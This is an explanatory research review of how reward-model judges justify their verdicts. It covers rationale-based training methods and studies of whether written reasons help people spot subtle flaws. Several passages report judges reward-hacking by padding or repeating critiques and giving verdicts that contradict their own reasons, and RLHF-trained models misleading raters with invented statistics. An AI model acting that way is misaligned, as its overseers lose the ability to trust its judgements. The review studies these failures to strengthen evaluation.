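All of these measures depend on the reference rationale. For HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro combine the comments of several annotators into one rationale. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such comments, so they gave Gemini the label and had it write a justification. They told it to look for important differences first and, if there were none, to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting.

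A reference written this way is also an explanation after the fact. If the rater who compared the two Everest responses had chosen by length, Gemini would probably still have cited the correct boiling point. The reference is a good standard for a sound reason, but we can't use it to learn what the rater was thinking. If the stored label were wrong, Gemini would have to invent a reason to prefer the worse response, and a judge that agreed with the label could fail for giving a different reason.

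Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether each rationale matched the reference, and was one of the models ranked. It came first on all three datasets, with spurious correctness as low as 1.6%. Some of that lead may reflect agreement with its own way of explaining things. This matters less when comparing the other models, such as GPT-5 and RRM-32B, which did not help write the references.

The same problem is milder in the other two studies. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, GPT-5 prepared the lists of human reasons and was also among the highest-scoring models, but it was instructed not to add its own judgements. In the paper on natural language feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the critiques and also had the lowest error rate of the three models named above, but the references were the annotators' own comments.

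A judge can also give a valid reason that is missing from the reference. One pair in Wang and colleagues' tests concerned a list of moves for a video-game character. After outcome-only training, the judge pointed out that response B misspelled the character's name, Valencia, as "Valcia". This was true and relevant, but the judge got no credit for it because the annotators had listed only three other faults: the wrong name for the setting, inconsistent formatting and a missing section. The judge also got no credit for praising response A for including all the required sections, although the annotators had complained that B lacked one.

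The way the researchers built the lists makes such misses more likely. The lists include only faults, so praise for a response's real strengths is hard to match to them. The rise in one-sided praise and the fall in rationale consistency are therefore partly the same finding. The lists also combine comments from several annotators, while the judge may give only five reasons. On a pair with seven human reasons, even a perfect judge could score at most 5/7, or about 0.71.

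People who agree on a label often explain it differently, so even a careful annotator could score far below 1 at recovering the reasons that others gave. We would need to know that human score to interpret a model's score of 0.4, which doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons are bad.

The measure can also give credit for a reason that doesn't support the verdict. One of o3's three matches in the advertising example was that response B left out the idea of playing in advance. Noticing this fault is a sign of careful reading, but it can't be why o3 preferred B.

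Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can justify the same label, but they argue that this matters little in practice because strong models from different developers rarely fail the check. The low failure rates for GPT-5 and Claude support this argument, since neither model wrote the references. But strong language models may also explain things in similar ways, in which case their agreement would show that a reason is conventional, not that it is the only good one.

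The teams' reliability checks are encouraging but limited:

- On 53 right verdicts by Qwen3-14B, Gemini 3 Pro's decisions about whether rationales matched the reference agreed well with human decisions, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 would be perfect).
- On 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparison of core arguments agreed with a human label of sound or flawed 92% of the time. When it judged the critiques without human reasons to compare them with, agreement fell to 73%.
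- Replacing the language model that matched reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* hardly changed the scores. Models also ranked in a similar order on the creative-writing pairs, which had different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

The first check shows that Gemini applies the reference much as people would, but not that the reference is complete. The similar ranking on creative writing is more informative because those pairs had entirely new lists of reasons. It suggests that the measure can separate better judges from worse ones even if every list misses some valid reasons. So a large change in one judge's score is more trustworthy than the score itself.

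### Whether the stated reason decided the verdict

Comparing a judge's stated reasons with a complete list of human reasons can't show whether those reasons produced its verdict. Chen and colleagues note that a language model that can see both responses often constructs its criteria afterwards to defend a preference it already has. Such a model could give every reason on the human list even if it chose the response based on length.

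Sun and colleagues tested whether judge models' reasons change when the responses do. They made small edits to one response in about 1,000 pairs, each changing an important fact about it. Without the researchers' training method, Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of the edited point in 64.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 87.2%. Although Qwen usually updated its assessment, its rationales still repeated a claim that the edit had made false in 30.5% of cases, compared with 34.0% for Llama.

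This test can expose reasons that don't depend on the responses. But passing it shows only that the rationale changes to match the responses. The judge could still base its verdict on something it never mentions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how it decides.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from the reward model's preference between two responses and has a language model propose features that might explain it. These can be real strengths, such as better reasoning, or shortcuts, such as unnecessary length or a confident tone. A small edit must be able to add or remove each feature. The language model is told to explain the reward model's preference, "not which response is actually better". This approach needs no human reference, and it can also apply to scalar models because it doesn't rely on the reward model's own explanation.

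For the presentation example, a developer could remove the bullet formatting from the sympathetic response and add it to the one about the amygdala, without changing the advice in either. If the judge still prefers the sympathetic response, the formatting did not decide its verdict, even though its explanation cited the formatting. Another judge might cite empathy as its reason in the original pair, then switch to the amygdala response once that response has the bullets. Spurious correctness would count against the first judge but not the second, although only the second would teach a policy to add bullet points.

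## Training reward models on reasons as well as verdicts

If a judge picks good responses for bad reasons, its developer can try training it to give better reasons. Researchers tried versions of this idea on simpler models long before chatbots. In their film-review study, Zaidan and colleagues (2007) copied each review, removed a highlighted phrase, and trained a classifier to be less confident in its label on the copies than on the originals. Ross and colleagues (2017) marked features that should not matter and penalised a neural network if small changes to those features would alter its prediction.

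Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, applied the idea to pairs of AI responses. They had a language model explain why the winning response in each pair was better. They then changed direct preference optimisation (DPO) so that the policy also learned to produce the explanation:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

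Here $\pi_\theta(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the explanation $r$, given the prompt $x$ and which response won. $\gamma$ sets the weight on the explanation.

On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to produce a policy that beat the starting model 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Training with explanations reached the same rate with about 3,000 pairs, and its responses were 82% shorter on average than those from ordinary DPO. Just and colleagues noticed that responses became much shorter when the explanations mentioned conciseness, so the policy seems to have learned from the content of the explanations as well as from the labels.

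### Four reward rules

Four teams have since used reasons to train the judge itself by reinforcement learning. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and a second language model compares the rationale with a reference. Outcome supervision gives every correct verdict a reward of 1. The four teams instead adjust the reward for a correct verdict according to the rationale, and they give no reward for a wrong verdict.

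| Method | Reward for a right verdict | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM | The rationale's score, from 0 to 1 | Annotators |
| R-Align | 1 if the rationale passes a check, otherwise 0 | Gemini 3 Pro, using annotators' comments where they exist |
| RM-NLHF | 1, plus a bonus if the critique is sound | Annotators |
| RightDiff | The rationale's score, from 0 to 1 | A large Qwen model |

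RationaleRM is the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict's reward (1 or 0) by a score called average precision, which also takes account of the order of the judge's reasons:

$$q = \frac{1}{H}\sum_k P_k\,m_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose annotators gave four reasons and the judge gives three, and the judge's first and third reasons match. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the two matching reasons had come first, the score would have been 0.5.

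In R-Align, Lai and colleagues require both a correct verdict and a rationale that passes a check by another model. Checking every rationale with Gemini 3 Pro would have cost too much during training, so they used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, whose decisions mostly agreed with Gemini's.

In RM-NLHF, the method from the paper on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues compare the core arguments in the human's and the judge's critiques, as they did when testing existing judges. They measure the overlap with an F1 score, which is high only if the judge makes most of the human's points and adds few others. The judge earns the bonus if it scores above 0.5, and developers can set the size of the bonus between 0 and 1.

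RightDiff, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, also prescribes how the judge must reason. The judge lists the differences between the responses, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, compares the responses on each criterion and then gives a verdict. When the large Qwen model wrote examples of this process, the researchers hid the two responses from it while it wrote the criteria, so it had to work from the list of differences and could not easily invent criteria that favoured one response.

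RightDiff scores a rationale with the same one-to-one matching as rationale consistency, but counts only as many of the judge's points as the reference has. If the reference has three points and the judge lists eight, only the judge's first three count.

### What each rule does to a lucky verdict

RationaleRM, RM-NLHF and RightDiff all use group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that samples several judgements of the same pair and compares their rewards. Researchers call each sampled judgement a rollout. Its group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

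$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a judge produces four rollouts for the Everest pair, in which response A is correct. The first picks A and gives a rationale that scores 0.75. The second picks A because it is longer, and that rationale scores 0. The other two pick B. Outcome supervision gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying those rewards by the rationale scores gives 0.75, 0, 0 and 0, while adding a bonus of 1 for the sound rationale gives 2, 1, 0 and 0.

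| Rollout | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, multiplication | Advantage, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, rationale scores 0.75 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Right verdict, rationale scores 0 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Wrong verdict (each of two) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.90 |

Outcome supervision encourages a correct verdict based on length as strongly as a well-reasoned one. Multiplication discourages the length-based verdict exactly as much as it does a wrong one, while the bonus still encourages it slightly. R-Align uses a different algorithm, but its all-or-nothing rule would give the same advantages as multiplication if applied in the algorithm used here.

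Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, multiplication would still give the best rationale +1.73 if it had scored only 0.1 instead of 0.75. Training therefore reinforces a weak rationale as strongly as a good one when the others score zero.

The rules also differ on hard pairs. If both correct verdicts had come with rationales that scored zero, multiplication would have given all four rollouts the same reward, and the judge would have learned nothing from the pair. The bonus rule would still have rewarded the correct verdicts, as ordinary outcome supervision does.

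On easy pairs, where all four verdicts are right, outcome supervision gives no training signal because the rewards are equal. Multiplication and the bonus can both still separate good rationales from bad ones. If only one of the four rationales is sound, both rules give it +1.73 and the others −0.58. So once the judge has learned to get the verdict right, the bonus, like multiplication, discourages correct verdicts with unsound rationales.

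### Extending human critiques to pairs without them

Few datasets include human critiques. In RM-NLHF's main training set of 164,062 pairs, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 had them. Wang and colleagues trained an auxiliary model, the meta reward model (MetaRM), to reward critiques on the rest.

The judge first writes several critiques of each HelpSteer3 pair, and the researchers work out their rewards by comparing them with the human critique. MetaRM then learns to predict those rewards from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. It never sees the human critique, so it can also score pairs that lack one. If MetaRM predicts $\hat{R}$ for such a pair, a right verdict earns

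$$1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R} - 1)$$

When the verdict is correct, a MetaRM prediction of 1.6 gives a reward of 1.6 and a prediction of 0.7 gives a reward of 1, so a poor critique does not reduce the reward for the verdict. A wrong verdict gets no reward, whatever MetaRM predicts.

The judge's critiques change as it trains, and a MetaRM trained only on early ones gradually became less accurate. The researchers therefore updated the MetaRM at every step on the judge's latest HelpSteer3 critiques before using it to score the other pairs.

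They tested this by hiding the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. With a 7B Qwen judge, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 53.5% when the hidden half received only outcome rewards, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with an updated one. An 8B Llama judge scored 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6% in the same three setups. The updated MetaRM did about as well as using all the human critiques. Mixing critique rewards on one half with outcome rewards on the other did worse than using outcome rewards throughout, which the researchers attribute to conflicting signals.

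Both halves of that test came from the same dataset. In the main training run, MetaRM also scored critiques of mathematics, safety and social-media pairs after learning only from HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues warn that its critiques may not suit groups of people with different preferences.

MetaRM is a reward model, so it could learn surface cues like other reward models. If sound critiques in HelpSteer3 tend to use severe words, for example, MetaRM may reward those words. After training, RM-NLHF's judge used "unusable" and "critical" more often than a judge trained on outcomes alone. It may have found more real faults, or it may have just learned to use harsher words.

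### Checking a rationale without a reference

DeCert, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, scores rationales without using reference explanations. It treats each rationale as an argument for the verdict and gives it three scores between 0 and 1.

The soundness score measures whether the rationale's claims are true of the responses and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise. For coverage, a language model reads the prompt and both responses, but not the rationale, and lists up to six issues that should affect the choice. The coverage score is based on how many of these issues the rationale addresses with valid claims, and important issues count for more.

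Decision support measures whether the valid claims are enough to justify the verdict. For general questions, correctness and following instructions each have a weight of 0.30, completeness has 0.25 and clarity 0.15. When the rationale either settles a criterion fully or leaves it open, the score is

$$S_{\text{dec}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + W_{\text{for}} - W_{\text{against}} - W_{\text{open}}\right)$$

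where the three $W$ terms are the total weights of the criteria that favour the verdict, oppose it or remain open. A rationale showing that the longer Everest response is more correct and more complete has 0.55 in favour and 0.45 open, and scores 0.55. A rationale showing only that it is clearer scores 0.15. The formula counts open criteria against the verdict, so a judge can't justify its choice with one minor advantage.

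The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

Sun and colleagues use these scores to build training pairs for DPO instead of rewards for reinforcement learning. They sample eight judgements of each pair of responses and rank any right verdict above any wrong one. If all eight verdicts are right, they keep the judgements with the best and worst rationales, provided the scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of their 8,000 training pairs came from such cases, which outcome supervision can't use.

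In one of these cases, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gave 6.62 hours, while response B made a conversion error and gave about five minutes. Both judgements picked A. The one that identified the conversion error scored 0.98. The other, which described B's answer as factually correct and picked A for its presentation, scored 0.49.

The researchers also planted flaws in 2,000 judgements. The overall score dropped noticeably for 89.5% of those with invented evidence, 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict and 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also dropped for 16.5% of judgements where the only change was an added true point in favour of the losing response, so DeCert sometimes penalises fair judgements.

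Coverage is the weakest part. On 500 human-annotated examples, the model that lists the issues found only 29% of those in the reference lists. A judge can therefore miss an important issue without being penalized, or raise a valid one without getting credit.

### Results against outcome-only training

All five methods improved accuracy over similar judges trained only on verdicts. The table shows results for R-Align's 14-billion-parameter judge and the larger of RationaleRM's two judges. JudgeBench tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In DeCert's JudgeBench figures, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right with the responses in both orders.

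| Method | Benchmark | Outcome only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RationaleRM | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| RationaleRM | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| R-Align | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| RM-NLHF | Average of seven | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| RightDiff | RewardBench | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| RightDiff | RM-Bench | 71.8% | 76.1% |
| DeCert | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
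| DeCert | JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The paper on RM-NLHF gives its average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it reports average 63.4%. The gain over outcome-only training is therefore 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2.

RightDiff's results fit the idea that reasons help most when surface cues mislead. Before reinforcement learning, its judge scored 84.2% on RewardBench and 73.5% on RM-Bench, which includes well-presented wrong answers. Training with RightDiff's reward raised both scores, while outcome-only training raised the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score to 71.8%.

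Some of the gains may come from the models that wrote the references. R-Align's judge was trained on Gemini 3 Pro's explanations, while the outcome-only judge received only labels. R-Align's judge may have improved because its training explanations came from a stronger model, rather than because reasons are especially useful. RationaleRM and RM-NLHF are better evidence on whether reasons themselves help because people wrote their references, though both used language models to process or compare them.

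The judges' rationales improved too, but the improvement did not always carry over to new material. RationaleRM raised rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, its training dataset, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing with different annotators. Outcome-only training lowered the creative writing score to 0.17, so outside its training domain RationaleRM mostly prevented a decline.

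One-sided praise also fell from 18% of reasons before training to 0.05% after. Part of that drop may be due to format, since the human lists contain only faults.

DeCert's judge got better at matching human reasons even though it never trained on them. Its average precision on the HelpSteer3 lists rose from 0.21 to 0.26, and most of that gain came from the pairs that contrast good and bad rationales. This suggests that some of the same qualities help a rationale do well when it is checked against the responses and when it is checked against human reasons.

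#### Policies trained with these judges

Three teams compared policies trained with their own judge to policies trained with an outcome-only judge. Wang and colleagues found that RationaleRM raised a policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, from 62.0% to 69.1%. On the test's difficult general prompts, the score rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap.

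R-Align raised the policy's average score over eight tests from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller judge and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger one. With the smaller judge, the policy's score rose from 58.3 to 64.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition but fell from 30.3 to 26.9 on a test of following precise instructions.

Wang and colleagues trained two policies for 100 steps and had four language models compare their responses. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and it wrote shorter responses. Wang and colleagues also used RM-NLHF and the outcome-only reward model to pick the best of eight solutions to coding problems. The model solved 77.1% of the problems without this selection step, 75.0% with the outcome-only reward model and 86.0% with RM-NLHF. The coding result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on another model's preferences.

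Chen and colleagues compared RightDiff with other reward models when training policies, but not with an outcome-only version of the same judge. Sun and colleagues tested DeCert only as a judge.

### Padded lists and contradictory verdicts

Rewarding a judge for its reasons creates a new opportunity for reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The reward did not depend on whether the verdict followed from them.

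Rewarding good reasons even when the verdict is wrong causes milder problems. In RM-NLHF, doing so reduced average accuracy from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the judge stopped improving late in training. In RightDiff, adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them raised spurious correctness from 5.1% to 10.2%. Using MetaRM's score without a separate verdict reward slightly helped the Qwen judge but lowered the Llama judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%.

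Judges also learned to pad their critiques. RM-NLHF first scored critiques by recall, the share of human points that the judge recovers. The judge responded by making far too many points, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. Scoring by F1, which also penalizes points that don't match the human ones, discouraged this, but in longer runs the judge began repeating the same critique. Its rewards for critiques rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the model that compares the judge's critiques with the human ones to check for repetition first.

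RightDiff's experiments show what the matching rules contribute:

| Version of RightDiff | Differences listed per pair | Spurious correctness | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.3 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| No budget | 8.1 | 6.8% | 75.2% |
| One point can match several reference points | 3.5 | 9.4% | 74.5% |

Without a budget, the judge listed more than twice as many differences. When one point could match several points in the reference, vague statements scored well, and spurious correctness nearly doubled.

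RationaleRM may also be open to padding. Its average-precision formula doesn't penalize wrong reasons at the end of a list, so adding another reason there can raise the score but never lower it. Wang and colleagues limited the judge to five reasons in their tests but not during training.

Stricter matching also can't stop a judge from picking the longer response and then listing the reference reasons. That judge loses its reward only on conflict pairs, just as it would under outcome supervision.

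### When the reference reason is mistaken

The rater who misread response B's boiling point as 10 °C chose the right response for a false reason. If her comment becomes the reference, a judge that repeats the misreading matches it, while a judge that explains the effect of low air pressure does not.

If those two judgements are grouped with two wrong verdicts, outcome supervision gives each of them an advantage of +1. Multiplying the verdict reward by the reason score gives the misreading +1.73 and the sound explanation −0.58, the same as a wrong verdict. Adding a bonus of 1 for the reason instead gives the misreading +1.51 and the sound explanation +0.30. Training on reasons can therefore do harm where training on verdicts alone would have been neutral between the two judgements. The bonus does less harm than multiplication because a right verdict keeps its basic reward.

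Neither RationaleRM nor RM-NLHF makes the reward depend on whether the human reason is true. Wang and colleagues checked whether 93 of RationaleRM's lists faithfully reflected the annotators' comments. A specific false claim would pass both that check and the filter for vague remarks. With several annotators per pair, one misreading would usually be only one item on the list. RM-NLHF could spread such errors further, because MetaRM learns from the human critiques and then scores pairs that have none.

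R-Align is also unlikely to catch the mistake. When Lai and colleagues had Gemini combine annotators' comments, they told it to accept reported errors as fact, even if its own knowledge contradicted them. If annotators disagreed, it had to favor claims of objective error over preferences about style. An annotator's confident misreading could therefore override another annotator's minor but accurate comment.

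For training pairs without comments, Gemini generated a justification for the label, as it did for the benchmarks. This keeps a rater's bad reason out of the reference, but the label can still be wrong.

RightDiff handles both problems somewhat better. The Qwen model compares the responses without seeing the label, and the researchers discard its comparison if its verdict disagrees with the label or its quotations don't appear in the responses. The rater's misreading never enters the data, and the filter often removes pairs with wrong labels. But it also removes pairs on which the rater was right and the Qwen model was wrong, which may be the ones where human judgement adds most.

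DeCert comes closest to detecting a false reason, because its soundness check compares each claim with the responses. If a judge wrote that B gives 10 °C, the check should give that claim a lower score. However, DeCert checks only the judge's reasons, not the rater's. It also always treats the label as correct, so if the label is wrong, even the best argument for the better response ranks below a poor argument for the worse one.

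Just and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of bad reference reasons. They trained one policy on explanations reversed to mean the opposite, and another on explanations shuffled between pairs so that none was relevant. The policy trained on reversed explanations won 10% of comparisons against a policy trained on the original explanations and lost 87%. The one trained on shuffled explanations won less than 1% and lost 99%. All three policies were trained with the same preference labels, so bad reasons alone can do great damage.

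That experiment corrupted every explanation, though, and it trained a policy directly rather than a judge. Real comments mix good reasons with an unknown share of mistakes. A developer could estimate that share by running a check like DeCert's on the raters' comments before training on them. The check should catch the 10 °C misreading, but a comment such as "A is longer" would pass because it is true.

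## Whether recorded reasons help people catch subtle model failures

Raters' comments can be useful even if no model trains on them, because people can read them to see what the raters noticed and missed. This matters most for subtle failures, which are flaws that a hurried rater misses because the response still looks good, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim, a bug that appears only with unusual inputs, or a missing caveat.

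*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The model's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", which looks sensible but would also allow files in a folder called "/safedir_old".

A rater's reason for picking the secure version of a program can show whether she noticed the security hole in the other version. If she names the hole, a reviewer can run the code to confirm that it exists. If many raters mention only the comments, as one rater did in the median example, developers know to collect pairs in which the insecure code has the better comments.

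No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some raters to record reasons and others to give only verdicts, then counted how many known flaws in AI responses each group caught. The web search experiment had a similar design, but it measured relevance judgements. Studies of code review, translation and medicine may come closer, since people in those fields routinely check each other's work.

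The indirect evidence covers reasons that raters write themselves, critiques from someone else, and explanations from the model under review. Findings about one may not apply to the others. For instance, raters may check a model's output more carefully if they have to write a reason, but less carefully if they read someone else's.

### Reasons that raters write themselves

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how well people judge AI answers. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether a program or an answer about a long text was correct, and they gave a reason. They approved of the models' work more often after ordinary RLHF, although it was hardly more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong answers.

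Giving reasons clearly didn't prevent this. It may still have helped a little, but every participant gave reasons, so there is no way to tell. The reasons were more useful to the researchers, who used them to help screen out careless raters and to learn what had misled the rest. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of its statistics, which the model had made up. The verdict alone would have shown the rater was wrong, but not why. However, the researchers already knew the right answers, and a developer who didn't would have to check the statistics.

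Researchers can also use written criticisms to measure how often people miss a flaw. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and recorded what it was. Other people then listed every problem they could find, with no time limit, and found the intended flaw only 27% of the time. Their whole task was to find faults, so a rater who just adds a sentence to her verdict might well miss more.

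When someone has found a flaw, a written explanation of it helps others. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code and explain each one as if they had caught it in a code review. Contractors who compared critiques of this code agreed with each other more when they could see the explanation. But the people who wrote these explanations knew exactly where the bug was because they had inserted it.

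Ordinary annotators' reports are less reliable. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed a sample of 108 passages that people had marked for problems such as factual errors or propaganda, and judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct. A reviewer who accepted every reported flaw would therefore introduce many new mistakes. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in AI responses, deals with this by having a second annotator check each error after the first has highlighted it, explained it and said how serious it is.

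### Critiques supplied to raters

A rater who can't find a flaw herself may recognise it when it is pointed out. Saunders and colleagues gave some people up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. People with critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them, and the two groups took about the same time.

The summaries' writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But people with help wrote more critiques overall, so false alarms also increased. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

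The researchers had first tried giving people critiques while they compared two responses, which is closer to preference labelling. Critiques written by people made the comparisons significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques made no clear difference. This is some of the best evidence that one person's written reasons can improve another's verdicts. However, the researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five people who had not seen critiques, so a rater who spotted a flaw that those five had missed would have been marked wrong.

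McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. But it also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than the model alone, but more than people working without it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that a second reviewer preferred these teams' critiques to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

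CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person checked the response with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem made the response substantially worse. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of the responses first called flawless.

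The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious responses for the first group and some people may have accepted incorrect critiques. The researchers didn't test whether labels made with critiques lead to a better policy, because that would have cost too much. They warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

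### Explanations from the model under review

An explanation from the model that wrote the response differs from other kinds of help because, when the response is wrong, the explanation will usually support the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people got the question right.

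| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

People agreed with the AI more often when they saw an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the low figures in the last column don't represent everyday use.

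Some of the mistaken explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 430 million for South America and 213 million for Brazil. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. Only three questions had such explanations, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) also found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* that crowdworkers relied too much on an AI system's explanations when these were wrong.

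The effect may be weaker when people can check the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. Each figure comes from about 150 judgements, so the gap is only about four judgements.

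Zhu and colleagues also used AI raters to measure how preference training affects a model's explanations. They looked at wrong answers to grade-school problems that the raters had accepted without seeing the working. Once shown the working, the raters rejected 71.7% of these answers from the model before preference training and 60.2% from the model after it. This fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that RLHF can make errors harder to notice, although these raters weren't human.

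These studies suggest that a rater asked to record her reasons may copy the model's argument, as the person who trusted the invented statistics seems to have done. Her reason would then be specific and relevant but add nothing to what the model had written. Asking "What did you check, and where?" might work better than "Why is this response better?"

### Evidence, AI verdicts and debate

AI assistance can give raters evidence to check, a conclusion to accept, or both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared these options. People checked the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's responses. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Ten groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, or none of it.

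Search results with selected quotations were the only aid that clearly raised people's overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's own verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

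These benefits didn't last. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy. So even if recorded reasons help new raters, developers would need to test them again with experienced raters.

Other studies found that showing people an AI's conclusions helps less, or does harm, when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions led tutors and crowdworkers who were judging tutoring decisions into mistakes that a control group made less often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which structured assistance worked no better overall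 than letting people consult the model freely.

In a debate, AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is not evidence of a real gain (p = 1.0).

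Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a simpler version, in which raters saw one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" side by side, although it avoided the over-reliance that came from showing one side's full reasoning and verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which is closer to reward modelling, compares labels from a weaker judge who sees a debate, hears from a single adviser or sees only the answer, and concludes that debate helps. In all these studies, judges read arguments written by other people or by models, so the studies don't show what would happen if judges had to write their own.

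### A direct test

An experiment on recorded reasons would need answer pairs with known flaws. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* offers a template, although it tested only AI judges. For each question, a language model wrote a sound answer, then a version with one planted error, such as an invented fact or an omitted qualification. The researchers also created conflict pairs by padding the flawed answers to about twice their length.

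The experiment should include enough cases of omitted qualifications to analyse separately. On a difficult subset of that benchmark, the judge with the highest overall accuracy chose correctly on 76.3% of pairs, but on only 36.7% of the 30 pairs with an omitted qualification. Reporting only overall accuracy could therefore leave a failure to notice these omissions undetected.

Researchers could then randomly assign raters to three groups. The first would give only a verdict. The second would lock in a verdict and then give a reason. The third would write down the important differences between the responses before choosing. All three groups would see the same mix of pairs, with the better response longer in most and shorter in the rest. Some pairs should have no planted flaw, to measure how often raters report flaws that aren't there.

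The main measure would be how often each group chooses the sound response on conflict pairs. In the two groups that give reasons, researchers could also count how often participants name the planted flaw. People should grade the reasons about omissions, because the AI grader in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* wrongly rejected some valid ones.

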